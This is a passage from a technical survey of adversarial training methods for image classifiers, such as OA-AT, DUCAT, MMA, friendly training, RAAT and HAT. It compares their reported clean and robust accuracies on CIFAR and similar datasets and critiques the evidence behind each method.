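Addepalli and colleagues removed parts of the method from the ResNet-18 version to find out which ones matter. Setting λ to 0 removes LPIPS, and fixing α at 1 removes the mixed target. GAMA is the strong gradient-based attack from their earlier comparisons.

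| Version | Clean | GAMA at 8/255 | GAMA at 16/255 | Square Attack at 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full OA-AT | 80.24 | 51.40 | 22.73 | 31.16 |
| No LPIPS | 78.47 | 50.60 | 24.05 | 31.37 |
| No mixed target | 79.29 | 50.60 | 23.65 | 31.23 |
| Neither | 77.16 | 50.49 | 24.93 | 32.01 |
| Neither, radius fixed at 16/255 | 71.64 | 47.59 | 25.91 | 31.75 |

Removing both parts meant to account for changes of class lowers clean accuracy by 3.1 points and raises accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 by 2.2 points. With a fixed radius and a constant prediction (last row), clean accuracy is 71.64%. Letting the radius grow raises it by 5.5 points, and adding the two parts raises it by another 3.1.

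The fixed-radius version also has almost the same clean accuracy as AWP trained at 16/255, but its accuracy under GAMA at that radius is ten points higher. Since both train the model to keep its prediction constant, the difference must come from other changes to the training. One likely cause is the training attack, because OA-AT maximises cross-entropy while TRADES maximises the KL divergence, which Addepalli and colleagues consider a weaker attack.

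Some of the 2.2 points lost under GAMA could be harmless, because a model that correctly follows a change of class is marked wrong. But accuracy also falls by 0.9 points under Square Attack, whose perturbations are expected to keep the class, so the two parts seem to reduce real robustness a little too. The comparison lacks a useful baseline, the version with neither part, trained with a growing radius that stops at 13/255 or 14/255. That version might reach a similar clean accuracy without trying to detect changes of class.

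The same pattern held on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, removing both parts lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 60.27% to 57.77%, and fixing the radius as well lowered it further to 50.99%. OA-AT also works with L2 attacks. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 88.45% to 89.13% and accuracy under Square Attack at an L2 radius of 1 from 64.21% to 66.48%.

### High-contrast and low-contrast images

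Whether a perturbation changes the class seems to depend on the image's contrast. In examples from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Addepalli and colleagues found that high-contrast images kept their class even at large radii, while low-contrast images lost theirs at smaller radii. A change of 16 grey levels can alter a faint outline but barely affects an edge between black and white. Because many SVHN images have low contrast, the researchers treat only changes up to 4/255 as imperceptible on SVHN, compared with 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

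They then divided the test images by contrast and found that OA-AT's advantage over AWP under gradient-based attacks grew with contrast. They concluded that the extra robustness is against attacks that leave an image's true class unchanged, since attacks on high-contrast images are mostly of this kind.

This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The researchers inferred the link between contrast and changes of class from their own inspection of example images. High-contrast images may also be easier to defend, in which case any improved method might gain more on them. If the link holds, it is a reason to set the radius separately for each image.

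### Whether OA-AT can recognise a change of class

OA-AT uses the model's prediction as a proxy for human judgement, which can fail in two ways. If an attack turns a frog into a deer but the model still predicts a frog, the mixed target is also "frog", and training reinforces the mistake. The robust MNIST networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested made this kind of error. If the image still looks like a frog but the model predicts a deer, the mixed target rewards an ordinary adversarial error.

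The second failure may be common. When attacks at 8/255 fooled the model trained by Bartoldson and colleagues, most people chose the same wrong class in only about 11% of cases. This share could be higher at the larger radii where OA-AT uses the mixed target, but no one has measured it.

The evidence for LPIPS has a similar gap. Addepalli and colleagues assumed that attacks made on an adversarially trained network change the class of an image, and that attacks made on an ordinary network do not. LPIPS separated the two groups of attacks when it used features from an adversarially trained ResNet-18, but not when it used features from an ordinarily trained AlexNet, the usual choice.

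The assumption is reasonable, since Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks mislead people far more often than attacks on non-robust networks, though their perturbations were much larger. But an attack that fools a robust network has to change that network's features, so a large LPIPS distance is expected whether or not people see a new class. The test therefore shows that LPIPS can identify which kind of network an attack came from, but human labels would be needed to show that it can identify changes of class.

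The paper proves that for some λ, the strongest attack with the LPIPS penalty preserves the image's class. The proof makes λ so large that the penalty outweighs everything else, so the strongest attack hardly changes the image. In practice, the researchers chose λ = 1 because the attacked images still looked like the originals and larger values made the attack too weak.

Label changes probably also occur during the first three quarters of training, since the radius reaches 12/255 and some already occur at 8/255.

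### Extended training from a smaller radius

OA-AT increases the radius during training, which suggests that part of the clean accuracy lost at a large radius is due to how training reaches that radius. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban had already argued this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020). They found that adversarial training from random weights failed to lower the training loss at large radii, and that changing the architecture, optimiser or learning rate didn't help. Their solution, extended adversarial training, takes a model trained at a smaller radius and trains it at the larger one for just five epochs.

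The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-50 under a 200-step PGD attack, as percentages.

| Training radius | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | 87 | 53 | 18 | 1 |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75 | 56 | 32 | 10 |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33 | 28 | 24 | 16 |

Five epochs of training at 16/255 raise accuracy at that radius by 14 points and lower clean accuracy by 12 points. Training directly at 32/255 severely reduces clean accuracy and gives less robustness at 16/255 than training at 16/255 does.

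To explain why the starting point matters, Shaeiri and colleagues measured the adversarial loss of MNIST networks along a straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. At a large radius, the loss along the path from random weights was no longer convex, so gradient descent may not reach the good solution. From robust weights, it was close to convex, and the loss at the original radius stayed low throughout. Starting from an ordinarily trained network didn't help.

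Training from random weights at 16/255 doesn't always fail. Addepalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 this way with PGD, but it lost a lot of clean accuracy. Adding the extended method raised clean accuracy by 7.1 points to 72.04% and lowered accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 by 3.7 points to 23.01%. Combining extended training with AWP gave 75.28% clean accuracy and 22.61% under GAMA. OA-AT is about as robust as that combination at the same radius (22.73%), and its clean accuracy is five points higher.

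Shaeiri and colleagues also tried raising the radius gradually from zero. This worked on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the models either overfitted or had poor robust accuracy. OA-AT's schedule starts at 4/255, although starting it near zero didn't lower any measure by a full point. Something other than the starting radius must therefore explain the different outcome, perhaps the loss or the learning-rate schedule.

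Extended training improves the optimisation but still gives every attacked image its original label. On MNIST, a model whose training radius was extended from 0.3 to 0.4 reached 90% robust accuracy at 0.4. It probably mislabels many of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered by hand at that radius, because people saw a new class in most of them.

At a radius of 0.5, where no classifier can do better than guessing, one extended model seemed to have 80% robust accuracy until a stronger attack reduced the measured accuracy to between 14% and 20%.

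### SCORE and the definition of robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that the usual robust error asks for the wrong thing. Let p(y|x) be the true probability of each class for image x, and let p_θ(y|x) be the model's prediction. Their versions of the usual error and of their replacement, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), are

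$$R_{\text{usual}}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

$$R_{\text{SCORE}}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

SCORE differs from the usual error only in comparing the prediction on the altered image, x′, with the true probabilities for x′ instead of those for the original image.

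Suppose an image has a 90% probability of being a frog and a slightly altered version has a 60% probability. A model that predicts 90% and 60% has a SCORE of zero, but its usual error is positive because the usual error compares both predictions with 90%. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising SCORE therefore gives the true probabilities and does not reduce clean accuracy at any radius.

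Nobody knows the true probabilities for altered images, so training can't minimise SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing the KL divergence with a distance D that obeys the triangle inequality:

$$D\big(p(y|x'),p_\theta(y|x')\big)\le D\big(p(y|x'),p(y|x)\big)+D\big(p(y|x),p_\theta(y|x')\big)$$

Taking the worst x′ and averaging over images gives an upper bound, and a similar argument gives a lower one:

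$$|R_{\text{usual}}-C|\;\le\;R_{\text{SCORE}}\;\le\;R_{\text{usual}}+C$$

Here C is the average, over all images, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the radius. Reducing the usual error lowers SCORE at first. Once the usual error falls below C, reducing it further raises the lower bound on SCORE, because the model has become smoother than the true probabilities. In a one-dimensional demonstration, C was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise when the usual error fell to roughly that value. A larger radius can only increase C, so the bounds become looser at the radii where the new definition would matter most.

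In practice, the method is ordinary adversarial training or TRADES with squared error in place of KL divergence. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this change raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 81.47% to 83.50% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 49.14% to 49.44%. For PGD training, it lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points and raised AutoAttack accuracy by one point.

The gains look larger with a WideResNet-28-10 and a million generated training images. Clean accuracy rose from 85.97% to 88.10%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.73% to 61.51%. But in the same setting, lowering the weight β from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy by 2.0 points with almost no change in robustness, so the choice of β may explain much of the improvement.

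SCORE as tested doesn't solve the problem of perturbations that change an image's correct class. Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely class stays the same throughout the radius and only its probability varies. Their training loss still compares every perturbed image with its original label, and their L-infinity experiments stop at 8/255. They acknowledge that a trade-off between robustness and accuracy remains when data is limited.

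### Dummy classes

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, give attacked images their own classes. They had found that up to 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images were misclassified under every adversarial training method they compared, and concluded that requiring the same class for clean and attacked images is too strict. But many of those images may only be hard to classify, since a larger model trained by Bartoldson and colleagues failed on just 26% of test images under a stronger attack.

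Their method, DUCAT, doubles the number of outputs, so that each class has a paired dummy class. For CIFAR-10, it begins at epoch 105 of 130 and works as follows:

1. A clean frog gets a target of 75% "frog" and 25% "dummy frog".
2. An attacked frog gets a target of 100% "dummy frog".
3. The network minimises the average of the two cross-entropy losses.
4. At test time, the software converts "dummy frog" back to "frog".

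The network can thus process clean and attacked images differently, but it must still classify both as "frog". An attack that really turns the frog into a deer creates the same conflict as before.

With PGD training on ResNet-18, DUCAT appeared to raise clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 46.74% to 58.61%. But the AutoAttack result depends on Wang and colleagues' assumption that the attacker can see the doubled outputs but doesn't know which dummy class belongs to which real one.

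Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, dropped that assumption. AutoAttack tries to make any other output exceed the score for "frog", and the easiest one to raise is "dummy frog", which the software then converts back to the right answer. A successful attack has to push both scores below that of some other class. If z_y is the score of the true class and z_{y+K} that of its dummy, DAWA maximises

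$$a\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}(z,\,y)+(1-a)\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}(z,\,y+K),\qquad a=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y-z_{y+K})}}$$

The weight a directs more of the attack at whichever of the two scores is higher, and c sets how sharply the weight switches between them. DAWA also rescales the scores to avoid rounding errors in the gradient.

The table shows the effect on three DUCAT models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. MART is a variant of TRADES that gives extra weight to misclassified images, and Consistency-AT encourages similar predictions for differently augmented copies of an attacked image. All values are percentages.

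| Training method | Clean, without → with DUCAT | AutoAttack, without DUCAT | AutoAttack, with DUCAT | DAWA, with DUCAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 82.92 → 88.81 | 46.74 | 58.61 | 29.52 |
| MART | 77.93 → 80.65 | 46.70 | 50.18 | 39.83 |
| Consistency-AT | 83.42 → 89.51 | 47.72 | 57.18 | 31.32 |

DUCAT lowers robust accuracy in all three cases, by 7 to 17 points. The MART version has lower clean and robust accuracy than plain PGD training. The other two keep their higher clean accuracy, but they trade robustness for it, much as a model trained at a smaller radius would. On CIFAR-100, the PGD version of DUCAT has 70.71% clean accuracy but only 10.55% under DAWA, while plain PGD training has 56.56% clean accuracy and 25.02% under AutoAttack.

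Wang and colleagues also reported 28.00% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255 for the PGD version, twice that of plain PGD training. Yu and colleagues tested only at 8/255, where DAWA reduces this model's accuracy to 29.52%. Its true accuracy at 16/255 is therefore probably far below 28%.

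## Giving each training example its own radius

A clear photograph of a deer can change by 16 grey levels and still look like a deer, while an ambiguous photograph of a bird may start to look like a deer after a change of 8. A single training radius between these values is too large for the bird and smaller than necessary for the deer. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) proposed giving each image the largest radius that doesn't reach another class.

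Nobody can measure that radius directly, so most methods estimate it by attacking the model and checking whether its prediction changes. These methods usually raise clean accuracy at a test radius of 8/255, but some early robustness gains shrank or disappeared under stronger attacks.

*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two groups of points that a straight line can separate with a margin of 1.75 on each side. Adversarial training at a radius of 1 finds nearly the best line. At a radius of 4, no line can keep every perturbed point on its correct side, so training fits only some of the points and places the line badly.

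### Instance-adaptive training

Balaji and colleagues' method stores a radius εᵢ for each training image and updates it once per epoch. It attacks the image at a slightly larger radius, εᵢ + γ, and, if that attack succeeds, at the current one. The results determine a target tᵢ, and the stored radius moves a small part of the way towards it:

$$t_i=\begin{cases}\varepsilon_i+\gamma & \text{if the attack at } \varepsilon_i+\gamma \text{ fails}\\ \varepsilon_i & \text{if only the attack at } \varepsilon_i \text{ fails}\\ \varepsilon_i-\gamma & \text{if both attacks succeed}\end{cases}\qquad \varepsilon_i\leftarrow(1-s)\,\varepsilon_i+s\,t_i$$

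On CIFAR-10, γ is 1.9 grey levels and s is 0.1. Training starts with 5 or 10 epochs at a fixed radius of 8, because an untrained network misclassifies almost everything, which would make every radius shrink at once. The table follows one image through the next three epochs. The attack results are invented, and all radii are in grey levels.

| Epoch after warm-up | Current radius | Attack at the larger radius | Attack at the current radius | Target | New radius |
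| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.00 | fails at 9.90 | not needed | 9.90 | 8.19 |
| 2 | 8.19 | succeeds at 10.09 | fails | 8.19 | 8.19 |
| 3 | 8.19 | succeeds at 10.09 | succeeds | 6.29 | 8.00 |

The radius can move by at most 0.19 grey levels per epoch, so a single misleading attack does little harm. If the network stopped changing, the radius would settle at most 1.9 grey levels below the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds. The average radius rose to about 11, with some images given radii well above 8 and others below it.

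The table below shows results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as percentages. The attack is PGD with 1,000 steps at 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Clean, fixed radius | Clean, adaptive | PGD, fixed radius | PGD, adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20 | 87.26 | 42.36 | 41.16 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 86.85 | 91.34 | 44.84 | 46.54 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11 | 63.90 | 19.91 | 17.11 |
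| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 59.58 | 68.80 | 25.49 | 24.36 |

(Two other tables in the paper list the clean accuracy of the adaptive CIFAR-10 WideResNet as 90.67%.) Balaji and colleagues also trained models at every fixed radius from 1/255 to 8/255, and the adaptive models had a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of them. But the adaptive WideResNet's apparent gain in robustness on CIFAR-10 depends on the attack. Its accuracy was 58.20% against adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network, compared with 62.77% for the fixed-radius model.

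The ImageNet results look more like those of a smaller uniform radius. Compared with training at 16/255, the only fixed radius in this comparison, the adaptive method raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 50.99% to 62.71% and its accuracy under attacks of 8/255 from 49.11% to 54.63%. It lowered accuracy under attacks of 16/255 from 35.82% to 22.72%. These robust accuracies are much higher than MadryLab's because the attacks had to make the model predict one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than making it predict any wrong class.

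### Maximum-margin training

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, set the radius to the image's current margin, so that training always happens at the decision boundary. Their method, maximum-margin adversarial (MMA) training, minimises

$$\sum_{\text{correct}}\max\big(0,\;d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i)\big)\;+\;w\sum_{\text{wrong}}L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

where d_θ(xᵢ) is the margin and w is a weight. The first sum pushes the margins of correctly classified images up to a ceiling, d_max. The second is the ordinary loss on misclassified images.

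The margin depends on the weights in a complicated way, but Ding and colleagues prove that a suitable training step can increase it without an explicit formula. The step lowers the loss at the nearest point where the prediction changes. To find that point approximately, the method:

1. runs PGD at the stored radius εᵢ, which gives a perturbation δᵢ;
2. searches along the direction of δᵢ for the distance η at which the prediction changes;
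3. stores that distance, εᵢ ← η, and trains on the image at that point if η is below d_max.

If PGD at 8/255 fools the network and the prediction first changes at 5/255 along the same direction, the network trains on the image at 5/255. The next search starts from there.

A fixed radius ε can fail when it is larger than an image's margin, because lowering the worst-case loss then raises only an upper bound on the margin, and the margin itself may not grow. When ε is smaller than the margin, lowering the loss raises a lower bound on it. In an L2 experiment on CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues measured the margins of 500 training images. After PGD training at a radius of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with a ceiling of 3.

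The next table gives their L-infinity results on CIFAR-10. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all 320 PGD attacks, most of them generated using other models. The number after each method is its fixed radius or its ceiling, in grey levels.

| Method | Clean (%) | Accuracy at 8/255 (%) | Accuracy at 16/255 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, 8 | 85.14 | 46.47 | 12.33 |
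| PGD, 16 | 68.86 | 46.09 | 22.73 |
| PGD, 24 | 10.90 | 10.34 | 10.00 |
| MMA, 12 | 88.59 | 43.42 | 11.45 |
| MMA, 20 | 86.56 | 46.89 | 16.55 |
| MMA, 32 | 84.36 | 47.18 | 18.91 |

MMA is much less sensitive to its ceiling than fixed-radius training is to its radius. Raising the ceiling from 12 to 32 lowers clean accuracy by 4 points, while raising the fixed radius from 8 to 24 makes training fail completely. The ceiling only limits how far training pushes a margin, so an image that can't reach it keeps a smaller radius.

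### Customised training

A larger fixed radius can lower test accuracy under attack even when the network fits the training set. Cheng and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at radii of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and tested all three models at 0.01, about 2.6/255. Each model correctly classified over 99% of attacked training images, but accuracy on attacked test images fell from 69.79% to 66.04% as the training radius grew.

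Their method, customised adversarial training, starts every radius at zero and raises it by a fixed amount h whenever an attack at the larger radius fails:

$$\varepsilon_i\leftarrow\begin{cases}\min(\varepsilon_i+h,\;\varepsilon_{\max}) & \text{if the attack at } \varepsilon_i+h \text{ fails}\\ \varepsilon_i & \text{if it succeeds}\end{cases}$$

With h = 0.005 and the customary maximum of 8/255, an image reaches the full radius after seven failed attacks, and its radius never shrinks.

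The method also makes the training label less certain as the radius grows:

$$\tilde y_i=(1-c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i+c\,\varepsilon_i\,u$$

Here u is a random set of class probabilities and c is 10. At the full radius, a frog image's label is 69% "frog", and the remaining 31% is spread randomly over all ten classes. The idea is that a model should be less sure of an image that has moved towards the boundary.

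With a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues report 93.48% clean accuracy and 73.38% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. But when they used the adaptive radius without the softer labels, robust accuracy was not significantly better than with ordinary adversarial training. Softer labels alone didn't help much either.

### Friendly training

Friendly adversarial training keeps the same maximum radius for every image but stops the attack soon after it fools the network. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argue that a full PGD attack often carries an image deep into another class's region. Attacked images from different classes then mix so much that the network can't separate them.

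In their version, PGD checks the prediction before every step. Once the prediction is wrong, the attack takes τ more steps and ends. If step number kᵢ is the first to fool the network and each step has size α, no pixel value has changed by more than

$$\min\big(\varepsilon,\;\alpha\,(k_i+\tau)\big)$$

This limit works like a radius for each image. With steps of 2/255, an attack that succeeds after two steps and continues for one more changes each value by at most 6/255. As the network becomes harder to fool, the attacks take more steps, so the limit rises without a schedule. Stopping early also saves computation.

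Zhang and colleagues found that raising τ above 2 continued to lower clean accuracy but hardly improved robustness. With WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10, friendly training at 8/255 reached 89.34% clean accuracy and 46.13% accuracy under PGD. Raising the maximum radius to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy only to 87.00% and raised accuracy under PGD, still measured at 8/255, to 49.86%. With the smaller ResNet-18, Addepalli and colleagues saw a drop of 9 points.

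Instance-adaptive training, MMA training, and friendly training with τ = 0 all use the clean version of an image if the network already misclassifies it. Some of the clean accuracy these methods recover may therefore come from not attacking these images, rather than from better radii for the rest.

### Early results under stronger attacks

The early papers measured robustness mainly with PGD, which can overestimate it. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists AutoAttack results for MMA, and Addepalli and colleagues tested friendly training with AutoAttack. The table compares these later figures with the original ones, all in percentages on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and includes plain PGD training as a baseline for each method.

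| Method | PGD attack, method | PGD attack, baseline | AutoAttack, method | AutoAttack, baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMA | 47.18 | 46.47 | 37.20 | 46.15 |
| Friendly | 46.13 | 45.80 | 48.14 | 48.58 |

The AutoAttack results come from different trained models, so each method should be compared with the baseline for the same attack. For MMA under AutoAttack, that baseline is the *SORA* result for the same type of network.

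MMA goes from a lead of 0.7 points to a deficit of 9. The networks and training runs differ, so the attack may not explain the whole change. But Ding and colleagues had already found that their original loss made the network's loss surface very flat around each image, which made it harder for PGD to find the boundary. They added a loss on clean images to reduce the problem. A gradient-free attack found nothing that PGD had missed, but they tried it on only 100 images.

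Friendly training does much better under AutoAttack. Its robustness goes from slightly above that of PGD training to slightly below it, and its clean accuracy is 3.2 points higher. At 8/255, it recovers clean accuracy while losing little robustness.

The customised model's 73.38% is the least credible of the early results. Its accuracy falls to 61.88% under the C&W attack, which compares class scores directly instead of using cross-entropy. Cheng and colleagues note that smoothed labels tend to help more against PGD than against C&W. A second version, trained with a loss similar to the one C&W uses, scores 71.67% under C&W, but it may be specialised to that attack. Four years later, Bartoldson and colleagues needed far more training data and computation to reach a similar score under AutoAttack. Cheng and colleagues also tried PGD with up to 500 steps and found a drop of only about 2%, but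 extra steps don't help an attack whose gradients are uninformative.

### Tangent directions and uncertainty

*TART* (Yi, Lai and Li, 2024) sets each example's radius according to the direction of the attack. Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and the method treats that part as a curved surface. A perturbation has a tangential part, which runs along the surface towards other natural-looking images, and a normal part, which leaves the surface. Yi and colleagues argue that training on perturbations with a large normal part moves the decision boundary unnecessarily and lowers clean accuracy.

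To estimate the surface, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. Changing one number at a time shows which directions in pixel space lead to similar natural images. The method then projects each attack onto those directions and measures the length Tᵢ of the projection:

$$\varepsilon_i=\begin{cases}\varepsilon_{\max} & \text{if } T_i \text{ is at least the median of its batch}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

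In an artificial problem with three input features, standard adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 56% to 77% but lowered clean accuracy from 100% to 92%. TART reached 79% robust and 96% clean accuracy.

TART always leaves half of each batch unaltered, so clean accuracy might rise even if it chose the images at random. A fair baseline would therefore attack a random half. The rule may also conflict with the aim of avoiding label changes, because TART keeps perturbations along the surface of natural images at full strength, and moving along that surface is a likely way to reach another class. To save time, the method also computes the surface directions before training, which rules out random cropping and flipping, two common ways to improve accuracy.

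*Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling* takes a different approach. Mitkiy, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling*, combine three signals from the classifier:

$$\varepsilon_x=\varepsilon_{\min}+\lambda\big(a\,\tilde g(x)+b\,\tilde H(x)+c\,\tilde u(x)\big),\qquad a+b+c=1$$

The signals are the length of the loss gradient (g), how evenly the predicted probabilities are spread over the classes (H), and how much the prediction varies when the network randomly switches off some of its units (u). The method rescales each signal to run from 0 to 1 within each batch, so the same image can get a different radius in a different batch.

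All three signals tend to be high near the decision boundary, so the formula as written gives the largest radii to the images closest to the boundary, the opposite of what instance-adaptive training does. Mitkiy and colleagues report better clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than with fixed-radius and earlier adaptive methods. If two opposite rules both help, the benefit may not come from matching each radius to the image's distance from another class.

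### Robust Alignment

Wang and colleagues tested how much the perturbation radius matters for images near the decision boundary. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with PGD at 8/255, leaving misclassified images unperturbed. During training, they counted a correctly classified image as a boundary example if an attack of 0.8/255 could change its prediction. They then trained some models with the attack on boundary examples reduced to 0.8/255 or zero, and others with the attack weakened on all the other correctly classified images instead.

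Weakening the attack on boundary examples had almost no effect on robustness, and a well-chosen small attack on them improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robustness. Wang and colleagues conclude that full-strength attacks on boundary examples complicate the decision boundary without making the network more robust.

The sizes of the two groups suggest a simpler explanation. In the same paper, a ResNet-18 trained with PGD has 82.92% clean accuracy and 51.81% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. So PGD can push about 31% of test images across the decision boundary by changing pixels by at most 8 grey levels. If these images' distances from the boundary are spread evenly over that range, only about 3% of test images are within 0.8 grey levels. The share may be different among training images, but changing the attack on such a small group might have little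 effect regardless of how close its images are to the boundary. Weakening the attack on an equally small random group would help distinguish the two explanations.

The resulting method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), uses a simple rule with a fixed reduction:

$$\varepsilon_i=\begin{cases}0.1\,\varepsilon & \text{if the prediction is wrong after an attack at } 0.1\,\varepsilon\\ \varepsilon & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

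As written, this rule also gives the small radius to most images that the network misclassifies before any attack. These images may outnumber the boundary examples, so they could account for part of the benefit.

RAAT's second component makes predictions change smoothly as an image changes. It creates two randomly cropped or flipped copies of an image, attacks both at the full radius, and blends the attacked copies. It then trains the network so that its prediction for the blend matches its predictions for the two unattacked copies, blended in the same proportions. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a vanishingly small radius, this penalises curvature in the network's output but not steady, linear change. The network's internal representation can therefore change in response to a perturbation, as long as its final answer stays the same.

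Wang and colleagues tested RAAT with AutoAttack at 8/255 and averaged the results over three runs. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, both as percentages. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images.

| Dataset and network | PGD training | Consistency-AT | RAAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92 / 46.74 | 83.42 / 47.72 | 83.69 / 47.94 |
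| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49 / 50.96 | 86.90 / 50.83 | 87.54 / 51.76 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56 / 25.02 | 58.53 / 25.39 | 58.53 / 25.65 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95 / 27.27 | 60.84 / 27.74 | 59.89 / 27.81 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32 / 17.07 | 46.54 / 17.60 | 46.77 / 17.88 |

RAAT improves both measures over PGD training in four of the five rows, which a smaller uniform radius would not normally do. But the gains are small, and with ResNet-18, Consistency-AT achieves most of them. It also encourages similar predictions for different copies of an image. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT beats Consistency-AT by about 0.3 points in clean accuracy and 0.2 under AutoAttack, which is similar to the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues also tested RAAT's two components separately and found that each improved clean and robust accuracy.

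Testing with a weak attack can greatly overstate a method's advantage. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a variant of RAAT that uses the loss function from MART beats PGD training by 3.1 points under ten-step PGD but by only 0.8 under AutoAttack. Both figures come from the same trained models.

Wang and colleagues also added RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger method that averages the network's weights over training. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.72% to 51.65%, so both gains were again below one percentage point.

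### Radii based on the model's errors

Most of these methods measure how far an image is from the model's decision boundary, which may be far from the point where people would see a different class. Suppose a picture clearly shows a horse, but the model relies on the grassy background, so an attack on the grass changes the prediction. Instance-adaptive training then shrinks the radius for that picture, even though people would still see a horse, and the model is trained less against the attack that exposed its mistake.

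The rule can also set the radius too large. If a perturbation changes the true class but the model keeps its original prediction, as the robust MNIST networks did, the rule counts the attack as a failure and raises the radius. A weak training attack has the same effect, because the rule also raises the radius when an adversarial example exists but the attack fails to find it.

Balaji and colleagues offer some evidence that the radii are meaningful. In the examples they show, images with small radii look ambiguous and visibly change class under larger attacks, while images with large radii keep their class. But they judged these examples themselves and did not measure agreement with human labels across the dataset.

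Agreement with human judgment could be poor at 8/255, because when attacks fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' network, people rarely saw the same wrong class as the model. If training images behave similarly, a successful attack usually means that the model is wrong, and only occasionally that the radius is too large for the image.

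## Overlarge margins and training with helper examples

Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT) keeps the same radius for every image but adds a second, usually mislabelled image outside that radius, which stops the decision boundary from moving further from the original image than the radius requires. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, HAT's clean accuracy is 2 to 4 points higher than that of TRADES, and its robust accuracy is at most about one point lower. Its designers argue that adversarial training loses accuracy because it makes some margins too large, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that HAT works.

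### The excess-margin claim

Ordinary training leaves many images close to the decision boundary. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) presents evidence that ordinary training increases the smallest margin in the training set but reduces the average margin, which makes a network accurate but easy to attack. Adversarial training moves the boundary farther from the images. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that it increases the margin along certain adversarial directions more than robustness requires, and they attribute the loss of clean accuracy to this excess.

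The claim concerns the margin along particular directions, but robustness depends only on the overall margin. Suppose a frog image has an overall margin of 9 grey levels but a margin of 30 along a direction that an attack found earlier in training. At a radius of 8, the image would be just as robust if the larger margin were 10. The network also labels images in the remaining 20 levels "frog", and some of them may be deer.

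The training loss can push the decision boundary further than robustness requires. TRADES penalises any change in the predicted probabilities, even if the predicted class stays the same. If a two-class network gives the clean image a 99% probability of being a frog and the attacked image 60%, its prediction is already robust, but the KL penalty is still about 0.46. Training can reduce the penalty by moving the boundary further from the attacked image. Cross-entropy can also push the boundary too far, because it keeps falling as the right class's probability approaches one.

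### How HAT works

HAT adds a third term to the TRADES loss. *HALO* (2025), a paper on detecting inputs unlike the training data, writes out the full loss, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes the same helper images. The method works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network, f_std, on clean images only.
2. For each training image x, attack the network in training, as TRADES does, to find a perturbation δ within the radius.
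3. Double the perturbation to make the helper example, x + 2δ.
4. Classify the attacked image, x + δ, with the ordinary network, and use the predicted class ỹ as the helper's label.
5. Update the weights to reduce the sum of three losses:

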